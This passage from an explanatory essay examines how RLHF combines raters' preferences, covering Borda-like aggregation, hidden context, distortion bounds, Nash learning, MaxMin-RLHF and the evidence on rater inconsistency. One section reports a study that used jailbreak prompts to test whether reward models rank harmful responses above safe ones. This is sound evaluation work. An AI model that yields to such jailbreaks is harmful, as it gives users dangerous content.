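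This example assumes that people always choose the response that is better for them. If they choose less consistently when they care less, their choices contain some information about strength of preference. Halpern and colleagues show that this information is still not enough in general, because the probability of a choice does not rise in proportion to the benefit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who gains 10 units from a response chooses it 99.995% of the time, so someone who gains 20 units can choose it only slightly more often.

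Asking people to rate their benefit directly would avoid this difficulty. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression on such ratings recovers the average. But the developer would then have to find a way to compare different people's ratings.

### Hidden context in a safety dataset

Hidden context can cause problems even when raters share the same values. In Anthropic's early preference data, raters compared some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets does not receive the criterion as an input, so it must combine both criteria into a single score.

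Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set and on the sets combined. They then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, to check whether each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

| Training data | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
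| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model judged helpfulness nearly as well as the model trained for that purpose, but it preferred the harmful response in a quarter of the jailbreak cases. A developer might well have wanted harmlessness to take priority whenever the two criteria conflicted. Pooling the labels instead produced a compromise that neither group of raters had been asked to make.

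The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in the original data. There, the prompts tended to reveal which criterion applied, since most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite one. The results show the effect hidden context can have when the prompt gives no clue to it. As a remedy, the researchers propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score.

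### Is reward learning value-neutral?

The theorem is a strong argument against treating reward learning as a neutral measurement of what raters prefer. The same rankings from our five raters could train the model to answer or to refuse, depending on which labels and responses the developer used. With all the labels, B's large win over C could make up for its narrow loss to A, which was not possible with majority labels. Either choice can be defended, but the defence depends on a view of how much each person's judgment should count, which the data do not provide.

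*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that in InstructGPT-style training, a policy trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors optimises an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. The same is true when the contractors are representative, because their labels must still be combined by some rule, and Borda and Copeland could still give different results.

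This doesn't show that Borda is a bad rule. It tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over responses that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. In our example, B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of two raters, so someone who values compromise could reasonably prefer B. But the three raters who put B second may intensely dislike both refusals and merely find the lecture worse, so their ranking is weak evidence that they would accept B. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that the Borda count can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

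An and Du suggest that Borda's tendency to favor consensus may help explain why some models feel like "the safe average", even without explicit safety training. This is plausible, but the theorem alone doesn't prove it. The most broadly acceptable response wins only if the developer has sampled it, and companies also instruct their models to be cautious, which could have the same effect. A direct test would be to train two models on the same comparisons, one with all the labels and one with only the majority label for each comparison, and check whether the first gives blander responses.

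### When the assumptions fail

The phrase "RLHF implements Borda" also overstates what the theorem shows about actual reward models. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) identifies differences between elections and RLHF that affect how results about voting carry over. An election usually has a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses. Raters compare only a few of them, so the reward model has to generalise to new responses and prompts.

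To generalise, a reward model can no longer score each response separately. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a linear reward model, which scores a response by a weighted sum of fixed features, cannot implement the Borda count in general. Suppose, for example, that a reward model can use only length, and every rater ranks a 500-word response first, a 10-word response second and a 50-word response third. The model will learn that longer is better, because that fits the two pairwise comparisons with the largest differences in length. It will then rank the 50-word response above the 10-word one, against the wishes of every rater.

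The Borda count could never do this, since it always respects a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a broad class of losses can produce such failures in linear models, and later work that extends the result to richer models. These proofs show that the failures are possible but do not estimate how often they occur. Modern reward models can use far more information than length. But Zhang and colleagues' reward model was about equally confident on contested and uncontested pairs, which suggests that modern reward models do not fit each pair separately either.

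The assumption that every pair comes up equally often can fail too. Pásztor and colleagues consider three equally common types of raters. From best to worst, the first type ranks three responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters therefore prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. With all the pairs present, the responses get the same score. If the dataset has no comparisons between A and C, A gets the highest score, and the model predicts that 80% of raters prefer A to C, though two-thirds prefer C. If the comparisons between A and B are missing instead, B gets the highest score, and if those between B and C are missing, C does.

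Many preference datasets contain only two responses per prompt. Borda and majority rule always agree when there are two options, so the theorem adds nothing for a single such prompt. But the two rules can disagree again when the model learns from many prompts at once. If raters elsewhere in the data often preferred polite refusals to lectures, the model may score polite refusals highly in general, even on a prompt where neither response was a lecture. How much this matters depends on which prompts the model treats as similar, which the developer does not directly choose.

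A reward model that departs from the Borda count for these reasons is no more neutral than one that follows it. Its ranking depends on its learned features and on which pairs were in the dataset, as well as on what the raters wanted. Outsiders also find it harder to criticise, because they can't work out the winner from the raters' judgments alone.

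## What the standard rule gets wrong and what could replace it

Because the standard rule depends on which responses are in the dataset, adding copies of one response can change the winner. Our five raters gave the full answer (A) an average win rate of 0.6, the polite refusal (B) 0.7 and the refusal with a lecture (C) 0.2. Suppose the dataset also contains three reworded copies of A, and raters treat all four versions alike. Raters prefer each copy to B by 60% to 40%, so B's average win rate falls to 0.52. Every version of A now has 0.54, so the model learns to answer instead of refusing.

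### Near-duplicate responses

A language model may write the same answer many times in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues therefore treat near-duplicates as a natural first test for reward learning. A method passes if adding a response very similar to an existing one barely changes any score. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard fit fails this test.

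Their repair gives copies less weight. It represents each response as a point in space, with similar texts close together, and weights a response by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. Training then multiplies the loss on each comparison by the weights of both responses. In one example, a response has a weight of 0.375. After they add a near-copy, the two have a combined weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. If the four versions of A shared a third of the total weight, and B and C had a third each, B would lead again.

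Procaccia and colleagues tested the repair on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of raters, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies of descriptions changed the standard model's highest-scoring topic from romance to art, while the weighted model's scores stayed roughly the same. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show how common the problem is in real data.

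The weights also depend on the space used to measure distance between responses. A strange response far from all the others gets a large weight, and two texts that differ only by the word "not" may lie close together even though raters feel very differently about them. The proof rules out the second problem by assuming that raters value nearby responses similarly. It also assumes that raters compare every pair many times, but a freshly generated response usually appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first.

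### When every rater agrees and the model does not

A reward model with limited parameters can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the other. In the earlier example, the model could measure only length. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that this can happen even when the model has all the features raters care about and could represent any one rater's preferences perfectly.

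The following example adapts the proof. The responses differ in how much detail they give about the coup and how courteous they are. The full answer has 2 units of detail and 1 of courtesy, the partial answer has 1 of each, and a curt refusal has 0 of each. Sixty percent of the raters value detail and courtesy equally, so they rank the responses in that order. The other 40% want as little detail as possible, so they rank them in reverse.

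Raters split 60 to 40 on every pair, and the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced at 0.54, 0.27 and 0. A model that adds up weighted features can produce these scores only by giving 0.27 points per unit of detail and none for courtesy. We then add a near-copy of each response. The copy of the refusal has 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more courtesy, and every rater prefers it to the original. The model scores almost entirely by detail, so it ranks the copy below the original.

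*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why the unanimous comparison has so little influence. When raters disagree about a pair, a large score difference in either direction produces a high loss, so disagreement limits how large the model's weights can be. Within that limit, training favors fitting comparisons between very different responses, because this reduces the loss most. The two refusals are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

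Training on majority labels doesn't solve the problem. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* shows that any rule for linear reward models that uses only majority preferences must sometimes override a unanimous preference. It proposes a version of the Copeland rule that never overrides a unanimous preference and matches the majority on every pair whenever a linear model can. But this rule is harder to add to existing training because it replaces the usual loss with a different kind of procedure.

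Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether developers can keep the loss and fix something else. Making the reward model more flexible is not enough, because the failure can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with simple neural networks of any fixed width if their parameters are bounded. It can occur with only three raters and two features, although the polynomial proof needs more responses as the degree rises (112 for degree 10). These are worst cases, so they don't show how often a large reward model fails on ordinary data.

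Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under certain assumptions, unanimity is recovered for linear models if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two responses in each comparison are always equally far apart. No real dataset looks like this, but the result suggests that developers could choose comparisons with unanimity in mind. This approach may be most useful for constitutions, where a few principles take the place of raters, because a large group of people will rarely be unanimous.

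### How much average benefit a method can lose

A method can pass both tests and still serve users badly on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how large this loss can be. In its model, each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each response. A method's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, taken for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means the method can deliver as little as half the best achievable average.

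Each user chooses between responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, with $\beta$ times the difference in benefit in place of the difference in scores. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the response that benefits them more. (It has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in the formula for policy training.) With $\beta = 5$, someone who gains 0.1 from a response chooses it 62% of the time, and someone who gains the full 1 chooses it 99.3% of the time. The lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, when each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, is

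$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

For $\beta = 5$, this is 2.5 × 1.0067 / 0.9933, or about 2.53. Even with unlimited data, the best method may therefore deliver only 39% of the achievable benefit. For $\beta = 1$ the factor is only 1.08, because less reliable choices reveal more about how much people care.

#### Why some loss is unavoidable

The loss comes from the curve that converts benefits into probabilities of choosing a response. At $\beta = 5$, a very small gain raises that probability at a rate of 1.25 per unit of benefit. A gain of 1 raises it from 50% to 99.3%, an average of only 0.493 per unit. Relative to their size, small benefits therefore influence the comparisons up to 2.53 times as much as a benefit of 1.

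Suppose 19.9% of users get a benefit of 1 from one special response and nothing from the others. The remaining 80.1% get nothing from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. With $\beta = 5$, every comparison splits 50–50, so an algorithm cannot use the comparisons to identify the special response. That response has an average benefit of 0.199, while each of the others has 0.080. If there are many responses, the algorithm will almost certainly choose one of the others, which provides only about 40% of the special response's average benefit.

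Collecting several comparisons from each user might help, because it could reveal whether the same people keep choosing the same response. Pooling the labels discards that information. But Gölz and colleagues prove that, even with the extra comparisons, the limit still applies to a broad class of rules, including Borda and Nash learning.

#### How the standard rule compares

For $\beta = 5$, the bounds are:

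| Method | Any policy allowed | Policy must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee, with one comparison per user | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Nash learning | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Standard RLHF | more than 2.53, at most 6.4 | no such limit; grows exponentially with $\beta$ in some cases |

The exponential losses arise when the responses in the comparisons differ from those the starting model produces. Suppose 3% of users get a benefit of 1 from response B and nothing from A or C. The other 97% get 1 from C, 0.2 from A and nothing from B. C appears in almost all the comparisons, but the starting model almost never produces it. The scores of A and B then depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. A does so 3.2% of the time and B 3.6%, so B gets the higher score. The trained model has to stay close to the starting model, so it can't switch to C and produces B instead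 of A. B's average benefit is 0.03 and A's is 0.194, more than six times as much.

A developer could create this mismatch by reusing comparisons that raters made for a different model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, defends RLHF by studying what happens without the mismatch. According to the summary in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$ if both responses in each comparison are independent draws from the starting model and the developer caps extreme scores. The best possible method has the same growth rate, though RLHF's constant may be worse. So a developer who wants a high average benefit may gain a lot just by collecting fresh comparisons.

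Distortion has limits as a standard. It assumes that everyone's benefits fit on the same scale from 0 to 1. It also measures only the average, so a policy with a distortion of 1 could still give a minority nothing.

### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, drops the single score per response. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes it, the method trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the first. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average:

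$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a random rater prefers a response drawn from $\pi$ to one drawn from $\pi'$. If there is a Condorcet winner, the policy always gives that response.

Nash learning differs most clearly from a single score when majorities form a cycle. Among the 23 raters in the earlier example, the full answer beat the refusal 12 to 11, the refusal beat the partial answer 13 to 10, and the partial answer beat the full answer 15 to 8. Each response loses to another, so Nash learning mixes all three. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins here are 1, 3 and 7, so the policy refuses 64% of the time (7/11), gives the full answer 27% (3/11) and gives the partial answer 9% (1/11). Each response wins half the time against this mixture.

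The partial answer was the Borda winner, yet it gets the smallest share. The rule can also lower a response's probability when that response becomes more popular, which Kim and colleagues list among its failures. Suppose one rater who ranked the full answer just above the partial answer swaps the two. The partial answer now beats the full answer 16 to 7, a margin of 9. The refusal's share rises to 69% (9/13), and the partial answer's falls to 8% (1/13).

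In return, Nash learning has the best possible guarantee on average benefit. By definition, its policy at least ties in a direct comparison with the policy that has the highest average benefit. When $\beta = 5$, comparisons exaggerate small benefits by a factor of at most 2.53, so the highest average benefit is at most 2.53 times that of the Nash policy. This holds however the developer sampled the comparisons, as long as every pair appears often enough. Adding exact copies of a response does no harm either, because the copies and the original share the probability that the original would have had alone.

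How much this matters depends on how often the rules disagree. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) found that in 73.8% of sets of 64 responses, the Borda winner was also a Condorcet winner, so Nash learning would choose the same response. Computing the Nash policy over a set of generated responses gave a win rate 4% higher than picking the response with the highest reward. These tests used a trained preference model and prompts from HelpSteer2, and one generated its responses with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters.

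Nash learning doesn't protect minorities. In the earlier 51–49 split, the majority's answer is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every alternative in a head-to-head vote. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy therefore gives that answer every time, just as standard RLHF does.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, aim to protect the group that the model serves worst. The method requires a record of which rater made each comparison. The developer chooses a number of groups, and the algorithm alternates between two steps, much as Dawid and Skene's method does. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, then refits each reward model to the raters assigned to it. If $r_g(y)$ is the reward of response $y$ according to group $g$, policy training then looks for

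$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r_g(y)\right]$$

with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy in that group's favour.

In a first experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. Standard RLHF produced positive reviews that did not reflect the preference for short ones, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both.

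The larger experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating two groups of raters with different tastes. The clustering step put all the raters in the right group by its fourth round. A single reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% when the other group was ten times larger. On one pair of groups, the MaxMin model beat the untrained model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. Standard RLHF on evenly split data scored 56% and 52%. The evaluation had only 50 prompts, so the eight-point gap for the second group is weak evidence.

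A more basic difficulty is that different groups' scores aren't directly comparable. Adding ten points to all of a group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but it can stop that group from having the lowest reward. A developer therefore has to decide how to compare scores across groups before applying the rule. The rule also ignores group size, so a group of 1% of raters that dislikes everything the others like could determine the policy.

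### Population-proportional alignment

Kim and colleagues want each response's probability to match the share of people who like it best. One way to achieve this is to pick a rater at random and give that rater's favourite response. Pooled comparisons don't reveal anyone's favourite, but they do limit how many people can have a particular one. Everyone whose favourite is $y_i$ prefers it to every rival, so their share can't exceed

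$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j)$$

The method sets each response's probability in proportion to this upper limit:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

For the 23 raters, the limits are 8/23 for the full answer, 11/23 for the refusal and 10/23 for the partial answer. The resulting policy can be compared with the first choices, which the method never receives:

| Response | Share of first choices | Proportional policy | Nash learning |
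|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 35% | 28% | 27% |
| Refusal | 39% | 38% | 64% |
| Partial answer | 26% | 34% | 9% |

Kim and colleagues prove that every response gets at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ (here 79%) of its share of first choices. With only two responses, the match is exact, so an answer that 51% of people prefer is produced 51% of the time. The guarantee becomes weaker with many responses, and no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee more than $2/M$ of the share with $M$ responses. The rule also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

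Kim and colleagues tested the proportional policy on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Its recommendations beat a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard RLHF and about 78% for Nash learning. But it gave every favourite film at least 49% of its proportional share, while the other two methods gave some people's favourites no chance of being recommended. No rule can guarantee both proportional shares and the choice of a Condorcet winner, so the method includes a setting that moves gradually from one to the other.

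The gains were smaller with a 3-billion-parameter language model and simulated raters. On prompts where groups differed in how much expertise they wanted, the least represented group got 14% of its share, compared with 13% under a standard method. The researchers attribute the smaller gains partly to noise from using GPT-4.1 to classify responses.

Proportionality suits matters of taste, such as films, better than questions of safety. If 5% of raters prefer a response with instructions for violence, a proportional policy might give those instructions in about one conversation in 20. It also doesn't guarantee that individual users get what they want. Someone who wants a refusal may get a full answer, or the reverse.

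### Group-conditioned policies

Brodkey and colleagues drop the assumption that everyone must get the same policy. Many chatbots already have information about their users, such as saved instructions or past conversations. If the groups don't overlap, a developer could run Nash learning on each group separately. But people belong to several groups at once, and ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most with little data.

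Their method instead keeps one policy and one weight for each group. A user receives a weighted mixture of the policies of all their groups, and each comparison they make updates all of those groups. It requires the list of groups in advance, each user's memberships during training and use, and one comparison per user.

With enough data, every group gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. When $\beta = 5$, the average benefit in each group is at least 1/2.53 of what the best single policy for that group would give. The shortfall almost disappears if nearly all members of a group have the same favourite response and the policy can move far enough from the starting model to give it. Small groups need more data, and a group that makes up 1% of users needs about ten times as many total comparisons as one that makes up 10%.

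Brodkey and colleagues used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees for their main test. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person and examined six overlapping groups, including some based on age, gender and coffee expertise. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The table gives the average distortion in the worst-served group.

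| Policy | Coffee ratings | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Group-conditioned | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On the coffee data, the worst-served group would have been better off with a random coffee than with Nash learning. Nash learning raised the average benefit across the population but lowered it for several groups. Group-conditioning avoided this but only narrowly beat the random policy. Brodkey and colleagues call the studies exploratory. They chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at some of the data, and deliberately included groups with unusual tastes, which group-conditioning is likely to help most.

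### Three aims and one prompt

These rules serve different moral aims. The guarantees for Nash learning and group-conditioned policies concern average benefit, MaxMin-RLHF protects the worst-off group, and population-proportional alignment gives each group influence in proportion to its size.

Suppose 60% of users get a benefit of 5 from a full answer to the video-game prompt, 4 from a partial answer and 1 from a refusal. The other 40% get 0, 4 and 10, respectively. Suppose also that everyone always chooses the response that benefits them more, and that MaxMin-RLHF has somehow learned the true benefits.

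| Rule | What the model does | Average benefit | Benefit to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average benefit | Refuses | 4.6 | 1 |
| Nash learning | Gives the full answer | 3.0 | 0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Gives the partial answer | 4.0 | 4 |
| Population-proportional | Full answer 43%, partial answer 29%, refusal 29% | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Group-conditioned | Full answer for the 60%, refusal for the 40% | 7.0 | 5 |

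Nash learning has the best guarantee, but here it chooses the response with the lowest average benefit. The guarantee limits the loss only when people's choices carry some information about how much they care. In this case they carry none, so Nash learning chooses the response that the 60% majority prefers.

Group-conditioning looks best on both measures, but only because the example assumes that people care solely about the response they receive. Someone who wants a refusal because they fear political violence probably doesn't want the model to answer anyone. If so, giving that person a refusal and everyone else the full answer hardly addresses the concern, and the developer must again choose one policy for everyone. I expect this problem to be common for prompts about safety and rare for prompts about style.

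If a bad response could seriously harm a group, MaxMin-RLHF's aim seems the most defensible of the three. Maximizing average benefit is more reasonable when the stakes are low and similar for everyone. A developer who can't decide between these aims could at least calculate what each rule would do on a set of contested prompts, as in the table, and publish the differences.

There is little evidence that any of the replacements works at scale. The largest language model in the experiments above had 7 billion parameters, and the only tests of proportional and group-conditioned policies that used real people's ratings involved films and coffee. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes RLHF as a technique that all the leading laboratories use. Those laboratories could still be using one of these alternatives, since a laboratory can change how it combines preferences and still call the result RLHF.

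## How much disagreement is error and how much is a difference of values

A policy that gives a minority its proportional share of responses makes sense only if the minority exists. Suppose 40% of the labels on the video-game prompt favour a refusal. Pooled comparisons would look the same whether those labels came from people who would want a refusal every time or from people who barely cared and might have chosen the full answer a minute later.

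### Three populations with identical labels

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no analysis of pooled labels can separate these cases. The table describes three populations that each split 50–50 between two responses when they have to pick one.

| Population | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, gives different answers | Would say "no preference" if allowed |
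|---|---|---|---|
| Waverers, who lean one way today and the other way tomorrow | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two committed halves | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Indifferent raters, who guess when forced to choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer has reason to treat wavering, divided and indifferent populations differently. Averaging is sensible when individuals waver between answers. When the population is split into two committed halves, the developer needs either separate models or a rule for choosing between their views. Indifferent users will be satisfied with either response.

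Collecting more labels per prompt does not help by itself. It reveals that a prompt divides raters, but all three populations still produce an even split. The developer has to ask the same people again. If rater $i$ chooses the full answer with probability $p_i$, two labels from that rater disagree with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. Averaging this over raters gives $D_{\text{same}}$. If $D_{\text{different}}$ is the disagreement between two randomly chosen raters, then

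$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The gap between how often two raters disagree and how often one rater contradicts themselves is zero when all raters have the same tendencies, and it grows as their tendencies move apart. When opinion on the video-game prompt splits 60–40, two raters disagree 48% of the time. If individual raters contradict themselves 20% of the time, the other 28 percentage points come from lasting differences between people.

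Researchers can separate raters who waver from those who are indifferent by offering a "no preference" option, but not by repeating questions. Raters also don't have to see the same pair twice. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater is not enough to distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one, but that two per rater are enough, under mild assumptions, to work out what types of rater there are. If the raters who want a refusal to the video-game prompt also want one for a thriller about an assassination, their choices probably reflect a lasting preference.

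Few preference datasets allow such checks. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Even with 100 repeats on one prompt, each disagreement rate would have a margin of error of 8 to 10 percentage points, so measuring lasting disagreement is more realistic for a type of prompt than for a single prompt. Raters who remember their first answer will also look more consistent than they are.

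### Raters who see an item twice

When researchers have asked raters to judge the same items twice, the results have varied a lot by task. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six raters judged some of the images again after five months. Their new scores correlated at 0.788 with their earlier ones, compared with 0.673 between different raters.

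Treating these correlations as shares of the variation in scores gives a rough estimate that 67% of the variation was common to all raters, 12% was personal but lasting, and 21% changed from one occasion to the next. Lasting differences therefore made up about a third of the variation that raters did not share. The six raters were the ones who had labelled the most images, so they may have been unusually consistent.

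In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored how subjective texts were, and little of their disagreement seems to have lasted. Their first scores for a subset of 250 texts were only weakly related. When two of the raters scored the subset again, their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, which was higher than either rater's correlation with their own first scores. If the original disagreement had come from settled views, each rater should have stayed closer to their earlier answers. More likely, they had not yet worked out how to use the scale.

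### Most disputes over chatbot replies are about style

Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed study of why people disagree about chatbot responses. They counted a pair of responses as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better, unless every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. In the MultiPref dataset 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did. Pairs with strong preferences on both sides made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

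To find the causes, they read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then sorted 50 more pairs from each dataset into these categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
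| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual predilections, not annotator error. The table is good evidence that the disputed responses usually differed in style, but weaker evidence about annotator error. The "errors" row covers mistakes in the responses, which some raters missed and others may have noticed but forgiven. The table could not include a row for careless clicks, because they can't be detected from the text of the responses. Zhang and colleagues also did not ask the raters for their reasons or show them the same pair again. Almost any two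 responses differ in length, and a rater who was close to indifferent could have picked either.

MultiPref has some protection against this, since its raters could declare a tie. Indifference is also a hard explanation to defend for pairs where raters had strong preferences on both sides. But the researchers who sorted the causes agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6), so the percentages are approximate.

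Even if all these preferences are lasting, most of them are matters of taste. A person who likes short answers is not wronged when someone else gets a long one, and a chatbot can satisfy both by asking which they want. Disputes about safety and refusals are common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, but rare in HelpSteer2. So the amount of moral disagreement in a preference dataset depends heavily on which prompts it includes.

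Standard training treats disputes over taste and over safety alike. A reward model trained on MultiPref's majority labels was as decisive on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Two much larger reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, did no better than chance at identifying the contested pairs. An AI judge named a winner on 74% of the contested MultiPref pairs and 73% of the pairs where raters agreed. When raters were split between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge chose the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. If a developer decides that a model should refuse whenever some raters object, such a judge will therefore tend to give that model lower scores.

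Forced choices can also make people seem more opposed than they are. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians could accept any number of the three responses to a prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two of the responses were acceptable to a majority. Chua and colleagues illustrate how more than one answer can be acceptable with the question of when Malaysia became independent. Some people would say 1957, when Malaya did, and others 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

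Chua and colleagues interpret the 79% as evidence that several cultural frames have support at once. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The figure mainly shows that people find many responses acceptable. This still matters for preference comparisons, because someone who accepts both responses but has to choose one may appear in the data to disagree with someone who chose the other.

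### Answers without opinions behind them

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should check whether raters have preferences before debating how to combine them. It draws on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people often gave unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

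People can also construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One rater scored the same neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 out of 100 one time and 54 the other. The reply may have seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

Raters may also interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting, and another practical. Each can answer consistently, so repeating the question will not reveal the misunderstanding. The remedy is to rewrite the question, since personalising the model would treat different definitions as different values.

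#### Repeated and reworded items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) introduced in *PLURIHARMS*, 100 Americans and others recruited online each rated 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues called raters inconsistent if they scored two similar items at least 15 points apart. Raters did this on 20% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

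In about half of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the two responses were not identical, so a rater could reasonably score them differently. The strictest test kept only the 44 cases where a rater had given different scores to the same response from the same model. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task, and one as a real but unsettled view. In one case, a rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

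All 25 non-attitudes concerned factual questions or routine exchanges, such as greetings and thanks. None of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks was a non-attitude. This partly follows from the method, because the researchers asked whether the content gave anyone a plausible basis for a preference before classifying each case. Even so, the results do not directly support the paper's claim that such failures are common in judgments about values. The study also selected only inconsistent cases, so it cannot show how often raters lack an opinion.

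PluriHarms never shows a rater the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts that made the same request in different words. On three such pairs, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The two reactor prompts may not have been equivalent, since their average scores were 80 and 65. A pair about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence of instability. Its two versions had nearly the same average (48 and 49), yet 22% of raters gave them scores more than 30 points apart. 5% of raters did so for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, which hardly anyone found harmful.

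#### What removing inconsistent raters changes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures seem to overstate the effect. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

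The flips come from simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent raters reached a different majority on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11 (7%). The reported 18.6% is close to the sum of these percentages. A change on 11% of prompts is still large enough to matter, and its direction matters too, because the more consistent raters judged prompts more harmful.

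### Does inconsistency mean that a rater has no view?

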